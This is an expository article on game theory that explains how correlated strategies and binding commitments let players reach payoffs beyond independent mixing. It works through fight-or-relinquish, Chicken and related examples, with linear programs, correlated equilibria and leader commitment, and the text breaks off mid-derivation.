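# Committing to correlated strategies to reach payoffs that a game alone cannot reach

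## Games, payoff profiles and correlated strategies

A correlated strategy is a plan in which one random draw determines what every player does. Formally, it is a probability distribution over combinations of actions, with one action for each player. For example, a couple might toss a coin to decide whether they both go to the ballet or both go to a boxing match. Players who choose separately can produce only some of these distributions, so they can reach only some of the average payoffs possible in the game. Players who share a random draw and commit to acting on it can reach the rest. To set up such an arrangement, someone has to work out which payoffs it could deliver, which promises must be binding, who runs the lottery and why the players would agree to it. The same limits apply to safe Pareto improvements, which are changes to a game meant to leave every player at least as well off,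 however they would have played the original game.

### A game with no good outcome for both players

In a normal-form game, each player picks one action from a list without seeing what the others pick. An outcome is a combination of actions, one per player. Each player assigns every outcome a utility, a number that represents how much they want that outcome. The list of all players' utilities for an outcome is its payoff profile. When the outcome is uncertain, a player's expected utility is the sum of their utilities for the possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Game theorists assume that each player prefers a higher expected utility for themselves.

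The payoff numbers already include everything a player cares about. In *Games and Decisions*, an early survey of the field, Luce and Raiffa (1957) reject the argument that decent people would forgo a small gain at another's expense, because any such scruple should already be in the utilities. Each player's scale also has its own arbitrary unit and zero, so a player can compare her own 5 with her own 2, but a 5 for one player need not be as good as a 5 for another.

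Kalai, Kalai and colleagues (2010), in *A commitment folk theorem*, use a game called fight-or-relinquish, which is small enough to work through completely:

| | Player 2 fights | Player 2 relinquishes |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 fights** | 2, 2 | 10, 0 |
| **Player 1 relinquishes** | 0, 10 | 0, 0 |

The first number in each cell is player 1's utility and the second is player 2's. The game could represent two claimants to an estate worth 10. If only one pursues the claim, that claimant gets everything. If both do, legal costs consume most of the estate and each gets 2. If neither does, neither gets anything.

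One action strictly dominates another if it gives the player more whatever the others do. Fighting strictly dominates relinquishing here: it pays 2 instead of 0 against an opponent who fights, and 10 instead of 0 against one who relinquishes. So a player who cares about her own utility fights, without needing to guess what the other will do. The result is (2,2), which is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither player can gain by changing only her own choice. Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham note in *Dominant Strategies* that an equilibrium in strictly dominant strategies is always the only one, so the game has no other equilibrium with higher payoffs.

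A payoff profile is a Pareto improvement on another if it gives no player less and at least one player more. In the prisoner's dilemma, the best-known game with strictly dominant actions, one cell of the table is a Pareto improvement on the equilibrium, and the difficulty is getting the players to choose it. Fight-or-relinquish has no such cell. Compared with the equilibrium payoffs of (2,2), player 2 loses 2 at (10,0), player 1 loses 2 at (0,10), and both lose 2 at (0,0). A binding agreement on a single outcome therefore cannot help both players.

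### Mixing separately and mixing together

The players might randomise. A mixed strategy is a probability distribution over one player's own actions, and when players mix independently, the probability of an outcome is the product of the separate probabilities. Suppose each player fights with probability p. Then both fight with probability p², which pays each of them 2, and a given player fights alone with probability p(1 − p), which pays her 10. The other two cases pay her nothing. Her expected utility is

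2p² + 10p(1 − p) = 10p − 8p²,

which peaks at p = 5/8, where it equals 3.125. That beats 2, but not by much, and the reason is waste. With p = 5/8 the players still collide in a fight 25 times in 64, and 9 times in 64 both relinquish and the prize goes to nobody.

If the players mix independently with different probabilities, one of them can expect more than 3.125, but they cannot both do so. When player 1 fights with probability p and player 2 with probability q, their expected utilities are p(10 − 8q) and q(10 − 8p), which differ by 10(p − q), so whoever fights less often gets less. If that is player 2, then p is at least q, so her q(10 − 8p) is at most q(10 − 8q), which is the same expression as before and never exceeds 3.125.

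Suppose the players toss one fair coin that both can see. On heads, player 1 fights and player 2 relinquishes; on tails, they swap. Each player gets 10 half the time and 0 half the time, for an expected utility of 5. Nothing is wasted, because exactly one player always gets the prize without a fight. The coin is a Pareto improvement on (2,2) only before the toss, when neither player knows how it will land. Afterwards, one player has 10 and the other has 0, which is less than the 2 she would have got by fighting.

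This coin toss is a correlated strategy. In symbols, a correlated strategy γ gives each outcome a a probability γ(a), and player i's expected utility under it is

u_i(γ) = Σ γ(a) · u_i(a),

with the sum running over all outcomes. Every independent mix is a correlated strategy too, namely one in which γ(a) happens to factor into a separate probability for each player. Narahari (2012), in *Correlated Strategies and Correlated Equilibrium*, puts the contrast in notation that is worth learning to read. If S_i is player i's set of actions and Δ stands for "all probability distributions over", independent mixing lives in ×Δ(S_i), a list of separate distributions, and correlated strategies live in Δ(×S_i), one distribution over the whole table. The second space is much roomier. In a two-by-two game independent mixing has two free numbers and a correlated strategy has three. With ten players who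 have two actions each, the count is 10 against 1,023.

The feasible set consists of all payoff profiles that some correlated strategy yields. It is the convex hull of the outcomes' payoffs (all their weighted averages). In fight-or-relinquish, it contains (5,5) and also unequal splits. A biased coin that favours player 1 with probability w gives (10w, 10 − 10w), which is better for both players than (2,2) when w is strictly between 0.2 and 0.8.

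Taking turns would have the same effect as the coin if the players met repeatedly. Luce and Raiffa expect players of a repeated game to end up alternating between each one's favourite outcome, and Kalai and colleagues point to the same alternation in fight-or-relinquish. Players can't take turns in a game played once, so the nearest substitute is a lottery over who gets their favourite outcome.

### Two separate obstacles

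Without outside help the two players cannot get (5,5), and there are two reasons for this that have nothing to do with each other.

The players cannot reach (5,5) on their own partly because they lack shared randomness. Only a fair coin flip between the two one-sided outcomes gives these expected payoffs. The two numbers in each cell of the table add up to 4, 10, 10 and 0, so an expected total of 10 requires all the probability to be on the one-sided outcomes, and an equal split requires exactly half on each. Independent choices cannot produce this distribution. If the players fight with independent probabilities p and q, they avoid ever both fighting only if p × q = 0, which means that one of them never fights, whereas the coin has each of them fighting half the time.

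The other part is that neither player would stick to the plan. Suppose the coin has landed against player 1, so that she should relinquish while player 2 fights. Relinquishing gives her 0 and fighting gives her 2. If she always fights while player 2 keeps obeying the coin, she gets 10 on heads and 2 on tails, an average of 6. Player 2 then averages 1, which is less than the 2 he would get by fighting back. Deciding whether to obey the coin is therefore itself a prisoner's dilemma. Each player gets 5 if both obey and 2 if both cheat, and if only one cheats, the cheater gets 6 and the other gets 1. A better coin would not change this, because what the players lack is commitment, a way to make promises they cannot later break.

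The table gives the highest payoff that both players can get at once when remedies are supplied one at a time.

| | Players cannot bind themselves | Players can bind themselves |
|---|---|---|
| **Each randomises separately** | 2 | 3.125 |
| **They share a random draw** | 2 | 5 |

Shared randomness alone does not help the players in this game. Fighting is strictly dominant, so it is the best action after any signal. Kalai and colleagues note that (2,2) is the only payoff profile the players can reach through a correlated equilibrium, which is a correlated strategy that players follow without being bound to it.

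Commitment alone lets the players of fight-or-relinquish get 3.125 each, but not 5. Even the 3.125 requires commitment, because a player who always fights gets 5 on average against an opponent who fights five times in eight. Kalai and colleagues find the same payoff of 3.125 in a similar game where each player has two ways of fighting. There it is the best equal payoff in the "program equilibria" of Moshe Tennenholtz (2004), in which each player submits a computer program that reads the opponent's program before choosing a mixed strategy. The programs provide commitment, but Tennenholtz's result covers only the payoffs of independent mixing, which excludes the coin toss. With both commitment and correlation, the players of fight-or-relinquish can get 5 each, and the commitment folk theorem that gives Kalai and colleagues' paper its title covers every two-player game in this way.

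Other games have only one of the obstacles, which is the best evidence that the two are separate. Luce and Raiffa discuss the "battle of the sexes", in which a man prefers a prize fight and a woman prefers the ballet, but each cares more about going out together. An evening at the fight gives (2,1), one at the ballet (1,2), and going to different places (−1,−1). If they toss a coin to choose between the two joint outings, each gets 3/2 on average. If they randomise separately, they miss each other so often that the best equal payoff is 1/4. Shared randomness is enough for this couple, and nobody has to bind them to the coin's result. Once it has landed on the fight and she expects him to be there, she gets 1 by joining him and −1 by going to the ballet alone.

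In the same book's prisoner's dilemma, both prisoners get 0.9 if they keep silent and 0.1 if they confess. Confessing is strictly dominant because it raises a prisoner's own payoff from 0.9 to 1 if the other keeps silent, and from 0 to 0.1 if the other confesses. Unlike in the previous case, the prisoners need only a binding pact to keep silent, not a lottery, because the outcome they want is a single cell of the table. Luce and Raiffa think that players who could make such a pact clearly would, but admit that they themselves would confess without one.

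Like fight-or-relinquish, a prisoner's dilemma can have both obstacles if a lone defector's payoff is large enough. *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality* (Aumann, 1987) gives an example in which each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 6 and the cooperator gets 0. Independent mixing can give each player an expected payoff of 7/3, if both cooperate with probability 2/3. Tossing a fair coin to decide which of them defects gives each an expected payoff of 3, which no mixed strategies can match. But the player chosen to cooperate would rather defect, so the players need something to hold them to the coin's result, just as they would with a pact to cooperate.

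### Where the idea comes from

The older part of the theory assumes that neither obstacle exists. Luce and Raiffa define a cooperative game as one in which the players can talk beforehand without distortion, the rules of the game enforce every agreement, and the negotiations don't change the players' utilities. They use the term "joint randomized strategy" for a lottery that the players agree on, and observe that allowing such lotteries enlarges the region of payoffs the players can reach. They find the assumption of unchanged utilities the hardest to accept. For example, a man who announces that he has already bought his ticket to the fight may anger his partner enough to change what she wants from the evening, in which case the payoff table no longer describes the game.

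Such lotteries were standard by the start of the 1960s. In *The Core of a Cooperative Game Without Side Payments*, Aumann (1961) starts from the set of all payoff profiles that the players can obtain through a "correlated mixed strategy", and he does not present the notion as new.

His better-known paper, *Subjectivity and correlation in randomized strategies* (Aumann, 1974), keeps the shared randomness but drops the assumption of binding agreements. Players observe random events that may be correlated with one another, and then each does what is best for herself. According to Forges and Ray (2024), in a fiftieth-anniversary review titled *"Subjectivity and correlation in randomized strategies": Back to the roots*, Aumann mainly wanted to know what happens when players base their choices on events such as horse races and elections, whose probabilities they may disagree about. Correlated strategies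 with agreed probabilities were a special case. Forges and Ray trace the name "correlated equilibrium" to another 1974 paper, in which Robert Rosenthal asked in which games unenforced correlation improves on Nash equilibrium. It cannot do so in fight-or-relinquish, because each player has a strictly dominant action.

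## Checking whether a payoff profile can be reached, and finding the lottery

Suppose the players can bind themselves to a shared lottery, and someone proposes a payoff profile, such as 5 for player 1 and 2 for player 2. The players need to know whether any lottery would produce it and, if so, which one. If they can write the game out as a table, they can answer both questions exactly with a short calculation.

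### Why the feasible set is a convex hull

The feasible set is u(Δ(A)), where A is the set of outcomes and Δ(A) the set of correlated strategies. It equals the convex hull of the outcomes' payoff profiles. If a correlated strategy gives each outcome a the probability p_a, its expected profile Σ p_a · u(a) is a weighted average of the outcomes' profiles, so it lies in the hull. Conversely, the weights that produce any point of the hull are themselves a correlated strategy, because the players may give the outcomes any probabilities they like. For two players, one can plot each outcome's profile as a point and stretch a rubber band around the points. The feasible set is everything inside the band, including the edge.

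With independent mixing the converse fails, since the players can no longer choose any probabilities they like. Tu and Juang (2017), in *The Payoff Region of a Strategic Game and Its Extreme Points*, give a game that shows the difference well:

| | Action 1 | Action 2 | Action 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Action 1** | 4, 4 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| **Action 2** | 0, 0 | 8, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **Action 3** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 2, 8 |

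Without a shared lottery, the players can reach (8,2) or (2,8), but not the midpoint, (5,5). If each tosses a private coin between actions 2 and 3, they mismatch half the time and expect only 2.5 each. The set of payoffs they can reach by independent mixing is therefore not convex. The profile (4,4), which looks like the natural compromise, is a corner of that set but an interior point of its convex hull. A shared coin toss between (8,2) and (2,8) beats it for both players.

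Tu and Juang also prove that the corners of the hull are always single outcomes, and that where the set for independent mixing has a curved edge, the edge never bulges outwards. It follows that some single outcome always has the highest total utility, even if some players' utilities are weighted more heavily than others', so a lottery can never raise the total above that outcome's. But a lottery can divide a high total in proportions that no single outcome offers.

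Authors use "feasible" for both sets. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) distinguish them as "feasible with correlation" and "feasible without correlation" in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*.

### Solving for the weights

To test a target profile y, treat the probabilities as unknowns and require that

- p_a ≥ 0 for every outcome a,
- Σ p_a = 1,
- Σ p_a · u_i(a) = y_i for every player i.

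This is a linear program, a problem in which every condition is a linear equation or inequality. Most linear programs also have a quantity to maximise, but here any solution is enough. The solutions are exactly the lotteries that deliver the target, so if there is no solution, no such lottery exists. Standard software solves linear programs in time polynomial in the size of the table, but the table can be too large. A game with thirty players and two actions each has more than a billion outcomes, and the program needs one unknown for each.

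Three outcomes are few enough to do by hand. Let their payoffs be (8,−1), (−1,8) and (2,2), which Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025), in *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, use in a game about two countries disputing a sea route. Call the three probabilities a, b and c. Adding the two players' equations gives y₁ + y₂ = 7 − 3c, and subtracting them gives y₁ − y₂ = 9(a − b). Hence

c = (7 − y₁ − y₂)/3 and a − b = (y₁ − y₂)/9,

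and since a + b = 1 − c, the target fixes all three weights.

| Target | Weight on (8,−1) | Weight on (−1,8) | Weight on (2,2) | Feasible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (5, 2) | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 | yes |
| (3.2, 3.2) | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 | yes |
| (5, 5) | 1 | 1 | −1 | no |
| (1, 1) | −1/3 | −1/3 | 5/3 | no |

The players could draw the first lottery with three tickets and the second with five. The other two targets would need negative probabilities.

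Comparing totals is a simpler way to show that (5,5) fails. Its total is 10, and none of the three outcomes has a total above 7, so no average of them does either. Sauerberg and Oesterheld note that 7 is also the highest total among all sixteen outcomes of the full game, so including the other thirteen does not make (5,5) feasible. Every infeasible target can be ruled out in a similar way, by choosing a multiplier for each player, possibly negative, so that the target's weighted total is higher than that of every outcome. (Geometrically, a straight line separates the target from the hull.) Software that finds no lottery can usually supply these multipliers, so a sceptical player can check the result with a little arithmetic instead of trusting the software.

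The target (1,1) fails because the lottery has to match it exactly, and no lottery over these three outcomes gives both players so little. This is true even though both would prefer (2,2), which they can have for certain. If the list also contained a war worth (−10,−10), then a 1/12 chance of war and an 11/12 chance of (2,2) would average (1,1). Players who can commit to destroying some of their own utility can reach (1,1) without the war. For such players, Sauerberg and Oesterheld's *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (2026) counts a profile as feasible whenever some correlated strategy gives every player at least as much as the profile does.

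### How many outcomes a lottery needs

Any payoff profile that n players can reach with a lottery can be reached with a lottery over at most n + 1 outcomes. Constantin Carathéodory proved in 1911 that every point in a convex hull in n dimensions is a weighted average of at most n + 1 of the original points, and a payoff profile for n players is a point in n dimensions. Two players therefore need at most three outcomes, and ten players with two actions each need at most 11 of their 1,024. A solution to the linear program might spread its probability over hundreds of outcomes, which would make the lottery hard to explain and the contract long, but the players can always replace it with a lottery within this limit.

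The proof moves probability between outcomes without changing anyone's expected payoff. In Tu and Juang's game, suppose the lottery gives a probability of 1/4 each to (4,4), (8,2), (2,8) and one of the (0,0) cells, so that each player expects 3.5. For every 5 percentage points taken from (4,4), the players can add 2 to (8,2), 2 to (2,8) and 1 to (0,0), and they still expect 3.5 each. If they continue until (4,4) has zero probability, the other three outcomes have probabilities 0.35, 0.35 and 0.3. If they instead move probability to (4,4) in the same proportions, (8,2) and (2,8) reach zero together, leaving 7/8 on (4,4) and 1/8 on (0,0). A shift like this is always possible when there are more than n + 1 outcomes, and each shift can remove an outcome.

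Targets on the edge of the feasible set need at most n outcomes instead of n + 1, because the edge has one dimension less than the set. This is why (5,2), which lies on the line between (8,−1) and (−1,8), took two outcomes and (3.2,3.2) took three.

A lottery with rational weights can be run by drawing from a finite number of equal tickets. If all the payoffs and the target are rational, such a lottery exists whenever any lottery reaches the target. Dargaj and Simonsen (2020), in *A Complete Characterization of Infinitely Repeated Two-Player Games having Computable Strategies*, require rational weights in their definition of feasibility, and lose nothing by it because their payoffs are rational. With irrational payoffs, rational weights can get as close to a target as the players like, but sometimes they need to reach it exactly. Tu and Juang construct a three-player game in which the only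 lotteries that improve on the equilibrium have two probabilities in the ratio √2 to 1. A finite number of equal tickets can't produce that ratio, and every approximation leaves at least one player slightly worse off. This problem never occurs in two-player games.

### Testing a target for waste

A feasible target may still be a poor choice if another lottery is a Pareto improvement on it. Oesterheld and Conitzer, in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, test for this with a second linear program, which appears in the proof of their Lemma 11. Its unknowns are again the probabilities p_a, and the task is to

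maximise Σ_i (Σ_a p_a · u_i(a) − y_i)

subject to

- 0 ≤ p_a ≤ 1 for every outcome and Σ p_a = 1, which make the solution a lottery,
- Σ_a p_a · u_i(a) ≥ y_i for every player i, so that nobody gets less than the target gives them.

The objective is to maximise the sum of the players' gains over the target y. If the maximum is positive, the solution is a lottery that Pareto-improves on y. If it is zero, the solution gives exactly y, so y is feasible and nothing in the set Pareto-improves on it. If no probabilities satisfy the conditions, no lottery gives every player at least their payoff in y.

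For (5,2) the maximum is zero, because the target already has the highest possible total. For (3.2,3.2) it is 0.6, because the players could drop (2,2) from that lottery and toss a fair coin between the other two outcomes, getting 3.5 each. For (5,5) there is no solution. For (1,1) the maximum is 5, although (1,1) isn't feasible with these three outcomes, so the second program can't replace the first.

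The arbitrary units of the players' utility scales do not affect whether the test finds an improvement. The constraints rule out losses, so the sum of the players' gains is positive exactly when somebody gains, whatever the units. The units do affect which improvement the software finds. Starting from (3.2,3.2), every profile on the line from (3.8,3.2) to (3.2,3.8) has the same total gain. If player 1's utilities were all doubled, which changes nothing about her preferences, the maximum would be at her end of the line, where she takes the whole gain. The players should therefore treat the solution as proof that they can do better, and bargain separately over which improvement to adopt.

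### Choosing between lotteries with the same expected payoffs

The two lotteries remaining from the quarter-each example both give each player an expected payoff of 3.5. In the first, a player gets 4 with probability 7/8 and 0 otherwise, so her payoff has a standard deviation of about 1.3. In the second, she gets 8, 2 or 0, and the standard deviation is about 3.4. The first may seem better for a cautious player.

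If the numbers are really utilities, a player is indifferent between a lottery and a sure payoff equal to its expected value. Utilities come from a player's choices between lotteries. If she is indifferent between getting some outcome for certain and a fair coin toss between outcomes worth 0 and 10, then that outcome is worth 5 to her by definition. A player who dislikes risk will consider a modest sure prize equivalent to the toss, so her utilities already reflect her risk aversion, and subtracting more for the lottery's spread would count it twice.

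The second linear program can mislead if the payoffs are amounts of money rather than utilities. Suppose the numbers in Tu and Juang's table were thousands of dollars. The coin toss between (8,2) and (2,8) would then average $5,000 for each player, and the program would show it improving on a sure $4,000 each. But a player whose utility rises with the logarithm of her money is indifferent between the two, because 8 × 2 = 4 × 4. Two players more cautious than that would both prefer the $4,000, so the coin toss would leave them both worse off. Asking the players about their preferences over lotteries before filling in the table avoids this error.

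Honest mistakes about utilities do more limited damage. An error in one outcome's payoff changes the expected payoff by the error times that outcome's probability, so the expected payoff is never off by more than the largest single error. If player 1 actually values the outcome (−1,8) at −3 instead of −1, the lottery for (3.2,3.2) gives her 2.4 instead of 3.2. But even a small error can make a target on the edge of the feasible set infeasible. If (8,−1) is really worth 7.9 to player 1, then (5,2) is no longer feasible.

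Making an arrangement can also change the payoffs, as Luce and Raiffa feared. Oesterheld and Conitzer give the example of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and the one who swerves loses face. The winner's payoff is his peers' admiration for accepting a grave risk. If the drivers arranged beforehand who would swerve, his peers would have little reason to admire him.

When the utilities are right and several lotteries give the same profile, the players can choose between them on practical grounds. A lottery over fewer outcomes makes a simpler contract. One with less spread usually has a milder worst result, which gives the loser less reason to regret the agreement. The first linear program can also find the lottery with the least spread for a given player, because once the expected payoffs are fixed, minimising player i's variance is the same as minimising Σ p_a · u_i(a)²,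 which is linear in the probabilities. In a two-player game, however, a Pareto-efficient profile normally lies on a line between two outcomes, and then only one lottery delivers it. The players have a choice of lotteries for such a profile only if more than two outcomes happen to lie on that line.

### Taking turns instead of drawing lots

If the same game recurs, the players can take turns, playing each outcome in proportion to its weight. To average (5,2), they repeat a cycle of (8,−1) twice and (−1,8) once. A cycle of five rounds gives (3.2,3.2). Dargaj and Simonsen observe that long-run average payoffs always lie in the convex hull, with weights equal to how often each outcome occurs. Turn-taking therefore reaches the same set of payoffs as a lottery, without a single draw leaving one player with the bad outcome permanently.

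This equivalence assumes that players care equally about all rounds, but they usually care more about early ones. Economists model this by multiplying a payoff by a discount factor δ, between 0 and 1, for each round it is delayed. With δ = 0.9, the three-round cycle gives about (5.31, 1.69) instead of (5,2), because player 1's good rounds come first. Fudenberg and Maskin (1991), in *On the Dispensability of Public Randomization in Discounted Repeated Games*, describe a way to correct for this, which they credit to Sorin. In each round, the players work out how much discounted weight each outcome has received so far and play the one furthest below its target weight. The resulting sequence gives the target payoffs exactly if δ is above 1 − 1/m, where m is the number of outcomes in use. By Carathéodory's bound, two players need at most three outcomes, so any δ above 2/3 is enough. Very impatient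 players can't do this, since hardly anything after the first round matters to them.

Unlike a lottery in each round, the sequence may give a player reason to abandon it partway through. For (5,2) with δ = 0.9, it starts with four rounds of (8,−1) before the first round that favors player 2. By then player 1 has received much of what she was due, and the rest of the sequence is worth only about 3.4 to her and 3.6 to player 2, so she may do better by deviating. Fudenberg and Maskin prove that sufficiently patient players can avoid this by using sequences whose remaining value stays close to the target at every date. They can thus sustain any feasible profile that gives each player more than the others can hold her to, provided the feasible set is not too thin. But how much patience this takes may depend on the target. *The use of public randomization in discounted repeated games* (2010) gives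 an example in which the set of equilibrium payoffs without a public lottery is never convex, however patient the players are.

Turn-taking can also reach profiles that no lottery over a single round can, if the players weigh time differently. Suppose they play (8,−1) and then (−1,8), and player 1 cares half as much about the second round as about the first, while player 2 cares equally about both. Her weighted average is 5 and his is 3.5. These add up to 8.5, although no single outcome totals more than 7, because the less patient player gets her good round first. Kim and Morooka (2023), in *Characterizing the Feasible Payoff Set of OLG Repeated Games*, find that players with identical discount factors can make the same trade if they are at different stages of life, like colleagues in a firm with a fixed retirement age. The set of profiles they can reach shrinks to the convex hull as the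 players become perfectly patient. As they become very impatient, or overlap for very long, it grows towards a box in which every player can have her own best payoff at once.

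## Deciding how much has to be binding

Some players, like the couple in the battle of the sexes, would follow a lottery's result without promising anything, while others have to be bound to it. Binding promises take effort to write and enforce, so anyone setting up an arrangement will want to know how few are enough.

A mediator (the party or device that makes the draw) may recommend an action to each player and leave her free to ignore it. The mediator may instead let the players accept or refuse the lottery before the draw, and hold those who accept to the result. One player, the leader, may bind herself while the others stay free, or everyone may commit. Each arrangement adds its own constraints to the linear program that tests feasibility, and binding the players removes or weakens those constraints.

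### Recommendations that nobody has to follow

Suppose the mediator draws an outcome from a correlated strategy p and tells each player only her own part. The strategy is a correlated equilibrium if obeying is best for each player when the others obey. For every player i, every action a_i that the mediator might recommend and every alternative b_i, this requires

Σ p(a_i, a_−i) · [u_i(a_i, a_−i) − u_i(b_i, a_−i)] ≥ 0,

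where a_−i stands for the other players' actions and the sum runs over all of them. A recommendation is also evidence about what the others will do, and the inequality takes this into account by counting only the outcomes in which player i hears a_i.

Chicken shows how far free players can get:

| | Player 2 dares | Player 2 swerves |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 dares** | −9, −9 | 5, 1 |
| **Player 1 swerves** | 1, 5 | 3, 3 |

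The game has two pure equilibria, in which one driver dares and the other swerves, and a mixed one, in which each dares with probability 1/6. Daring and swerving both have an expected payoff of 8/3, or about 2.67, against an opponent who dares that often.

If a public coin picks one of the two pure equilibria, each driver gets 3 on average, and neither needs a binding promise to follow the result. The loser of the toss would get −9 instead of 1 by daring, and the winner would get 3 instead of 5 by swerving. The drivers could also get 3 each by both swerving, but that would require a binding promise, since either would gain 2 by daring. No outcome has a total above 6, so even full commitment could not give both drivers more than the coin does.

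The mediator can also sometimes tell both drivers to swerve, as long as neither sees the other's recommendation. In this game, the constraints allow mutual swerving to be up to five times as likely as each one-sided outcome. With probabilities of 5/7, 1/7 and 1/7, each driver still expects a payoff of 3, but the payoffs vary less. A driver told to swerve thinks there is a 1/6 chance that the other will dare, which is just enough to keep her from daring.

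Private recommendations also raise the average payoff in other versions of Chicken. *Correlated Equilibria, Good and Bad* (Duffy and Feltovich, 2010) uses a version in which both players get 0 if they collide and 7 if they both swerve. If only one swerves, that player gets 3 and the other gets 9. Each player averages 5.4 in the mixed equilibrium and 6 with the public coin. The best correlated equilibrium with equal payoffs recommends mutual swerving with probability 3/7 and gives each player about 6.43. Players who could bind themselves would always swerve and get 7 each.

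The shortfall from what full commitment achieves can be much larger. *The Power of Mediation in an Extended El Farol Game* (Mitsche, Saad and Saia, 2013) studies a large crowd deciding whether to visit a bar. Suppose staying home costs each person 1, while going costs 2.1 if the bar is empty, nothing if 90% of people go, and 1 if everyone goes. Without a mediator, the best equilibrium costs people 1 on average. A mediator whom everyone had to obey could send 90% of them to the bar, for an average cost of 0.1. But if people were free to disobey, anyone told to stay home would go instead, knowing that going would cost almost nothing.

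When people are free to disobey, the mediator does best by telling everybody to stay home one night in twelve. Someone told to stay home then can't tell whether the bar is pleasant or empty, and has no reason to disobey. The average cost is 0.175, not far above the enforced optimum. If an empty bar costs only 1.1, however, the risk of finding it empty is a weaker deterrent. By Mitsche and colleagues' formula, the mediator must then tell everyone to stay home on about 45% of nights, which raises the average cost to about 0.55. Enforcement would still bring it down to 0.1. They prove that the ratio of the lowest average cost without enforcement to the lowest with it has no upper limit.

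Aumann argued in 1987 that rational players will play a correlated equilibrium even without a mediator if they share a common prior, meaning that they start with the same probabilities for everything, including each other's choices. Faruk Gul objected in 1998 that a common prior is hard to justify. A mediator who announces the lottery's probabilities avoids this objection, since everyone then starts from the same numbers.

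### Accepting or refusing before the draw

In 1978 Hervé Moulin and Jean-Philippe Vial proposed a weaker test, which later authors named coarse correlated equilibrium. Each player either accepts the lottery before the draw, and must then play her part in whatever it selects, or refuses and picks her own action without learning anything about the draw. The others remain bound if she refuses. She is willing to accept if, for every action b_i,

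Σ p(a) · [u_i(a) − u_i(b_i, a_−i)] ≥ 0,

where the sum now runs over all outcomes. This inequality is what one gets by adding up the earlier inequalities for b_i over all the actions the mediator might recommend. Every correlated equilibrium therefore passes, but so do some lotteries that a player would sometimes want to disobey, provided that she gains enough from the other draws.

If each player has only two actions, the weaker test makes no difference. A driver who refuses the lottery in order always to dare changes her behaviour only in the cases where she would have swerved, so her gain from refusing is exactly her gain from disobeying that one recommendation. Seeing a difference takes at least three actions, as in this game of Moulin and Vial's, which Georgalos, Ray and SenGupta (2020), in *Nash vs. Coarse Correlation*, took into the laboratory:

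| | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 3, 3 | 1, 1 | 4, 1 |
| **B** | 1, 4 | 5, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **C** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 2, 5 |

A strictly dominates C, and X strictly dominates Y. Once C and Y are eliminated, A strictly dominates B and X strictly dominates Z, so players who are free to choose end up at (A, X) with 3 each, the only correlated equilibrium. A lottery that puts probability 1/3 on each of (A, X), (B, Y) and (C, Z) gives each player an expected payoff of 10/3. A player who refuses the lottery while the other accepts can get at most 8/3, by playing A or X. Both would therefore accept, although a player who could still back out after the draw would often do so.

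A coin toss between (B, Y) and (C, Z) also passes and gives each player 3.5. That is the highest equal payoff in the feasible set, because no outcome totals more than 7. In this game, then, the players can keep the right to refuse and still reach that payoff, as long as they can't change their minds after agreeing.

### One player commits

Sometimes only one party can make credible promises, as when a firm publishes a policy or a security agency fixes its patrol schedule. In *Commitment to Correlated Strategies*, Conitzer and Korzhyk (2011) let this party, the leader, choose a correlated strategy, draw an outcome from it, play her own part and recommend the other parts to the followers. Their linear program maximises the leader's expected utility subject to the correlated-equilibrium constraints for the followers, but not for her.

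Removing constraints can't lower a maximum, so the leader gets at least as much as in any correlated equilibrium. Bernhard von Stengel and Shmuel Zamir had already proved this in 2010, and Conitzer and Korzhyk's program makes it almost immediate. The followers have no such guarantee, as their first example shows:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| **Down** | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

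Without commitment, player 1 plays Up because it strictly dominates Down, player 2 responds with Left, and each gets 1. If player 1 instead commits to a fair coin toss between Up and Down, player 2 is indifferent between Left and Right. The usual assumption is that he then plays Right, which is better for player 1, because she could make him strictly prefer it by adding a tiny weight to Down. Her payoff rises to 2.5 and his falls to 0.5.

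The leader in that example needed no correlation, and Conitzer and Korzhyk prove that with two players she never needs it. Suppose her plan sometimes recommends Left to the follower and sometimes Right. Whether he obeys a recommendation depends only on the mix of actions she plays with it. She can therefore always make the recommendation that gives her the higher average payoff, and keep the mix that goes with it. He still obeys, and she does at least as well as before. A recommendation that never changes gives him no information, so she can drop it and announce the mix as an ordinary mixed strategy.

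With three or more players the argument fails, because the followers may need to know different things. In Conitzer and Korzhyk's example, the manager of a wildlife refuge goes to one of two open spots. A lion goes to either spot or hides, and a photographer goes to either spot or stays home. The manager gets 2 if she is at the same spot as the lion, 1 if the lion is at the other spot and 0 if it hides. The lion gets 1 if it meets nobody and 0 otherwise. The photographer gets 2 for finding the lion, 1 for staying home and 0 for going out and not finding it.

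In any correlated equilibrium the manager gets 0. The lion can always hide, so it comes out only where it will meet nobody, but if the manager thought it might be at the other spot, she would go there. If she commits without sending signals, she gets at most 1/2. She has to stay at one spot, because otherwise the lion would risk meeting her wherever it came out. If the lion came out at the other spot more than half the time, the photographer would go there. With signals the manager gets 1. She tosses a coin to choose her spot, tells the lion to use the other one, and tells the photographer to stay home. The photographer knows that the lion is out but not where, so she gains nothing by making a trip.

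Signals also make the leader's problem easier to compute. She can find her best correlated strategy by solving a single linear program. Finding her best mixed strategy is NP-hard if the followers play whichever Nash equilibrium she likes best, so no known method is fast on all large games.

Leader commitment and acceptance before the draw both relax the correlated-equilibrium constraints, but each allows outcomes that the other rules out. The leader who tosses a coin between Up and Down would fail the acceptance test, because she would get 3 instead of 2.5 by always playing Up against Right. No leader can reach the 3.5 each in Moulin and Vial's game. If player 1 leads, player 2 is free to choose and never plays Y. In the six remaining outcomes, twice player 1's payoff plus player 2's is at most 9, which is its value at (3,3), so no lottery over them is a Pareto improvement on (3,3). The game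 is symmetric up to relabelling, so the same holds if player 2 leads.

### When everyone has to commit

Full commitment removes all the incentive constraints and leaves only the conditions for feasibility. Fight-or-relinquish, the dispute over an estate from the beginning, needs all of this. Let p_FR be the probability that player 1 fights while player 2 relinquishes, and name the other outcomes in the same way. If player 1 hears that she should relinquish, fighting would gain her 2 against a fighter and 10 against someone who relinquishes. Her constraint is therefore

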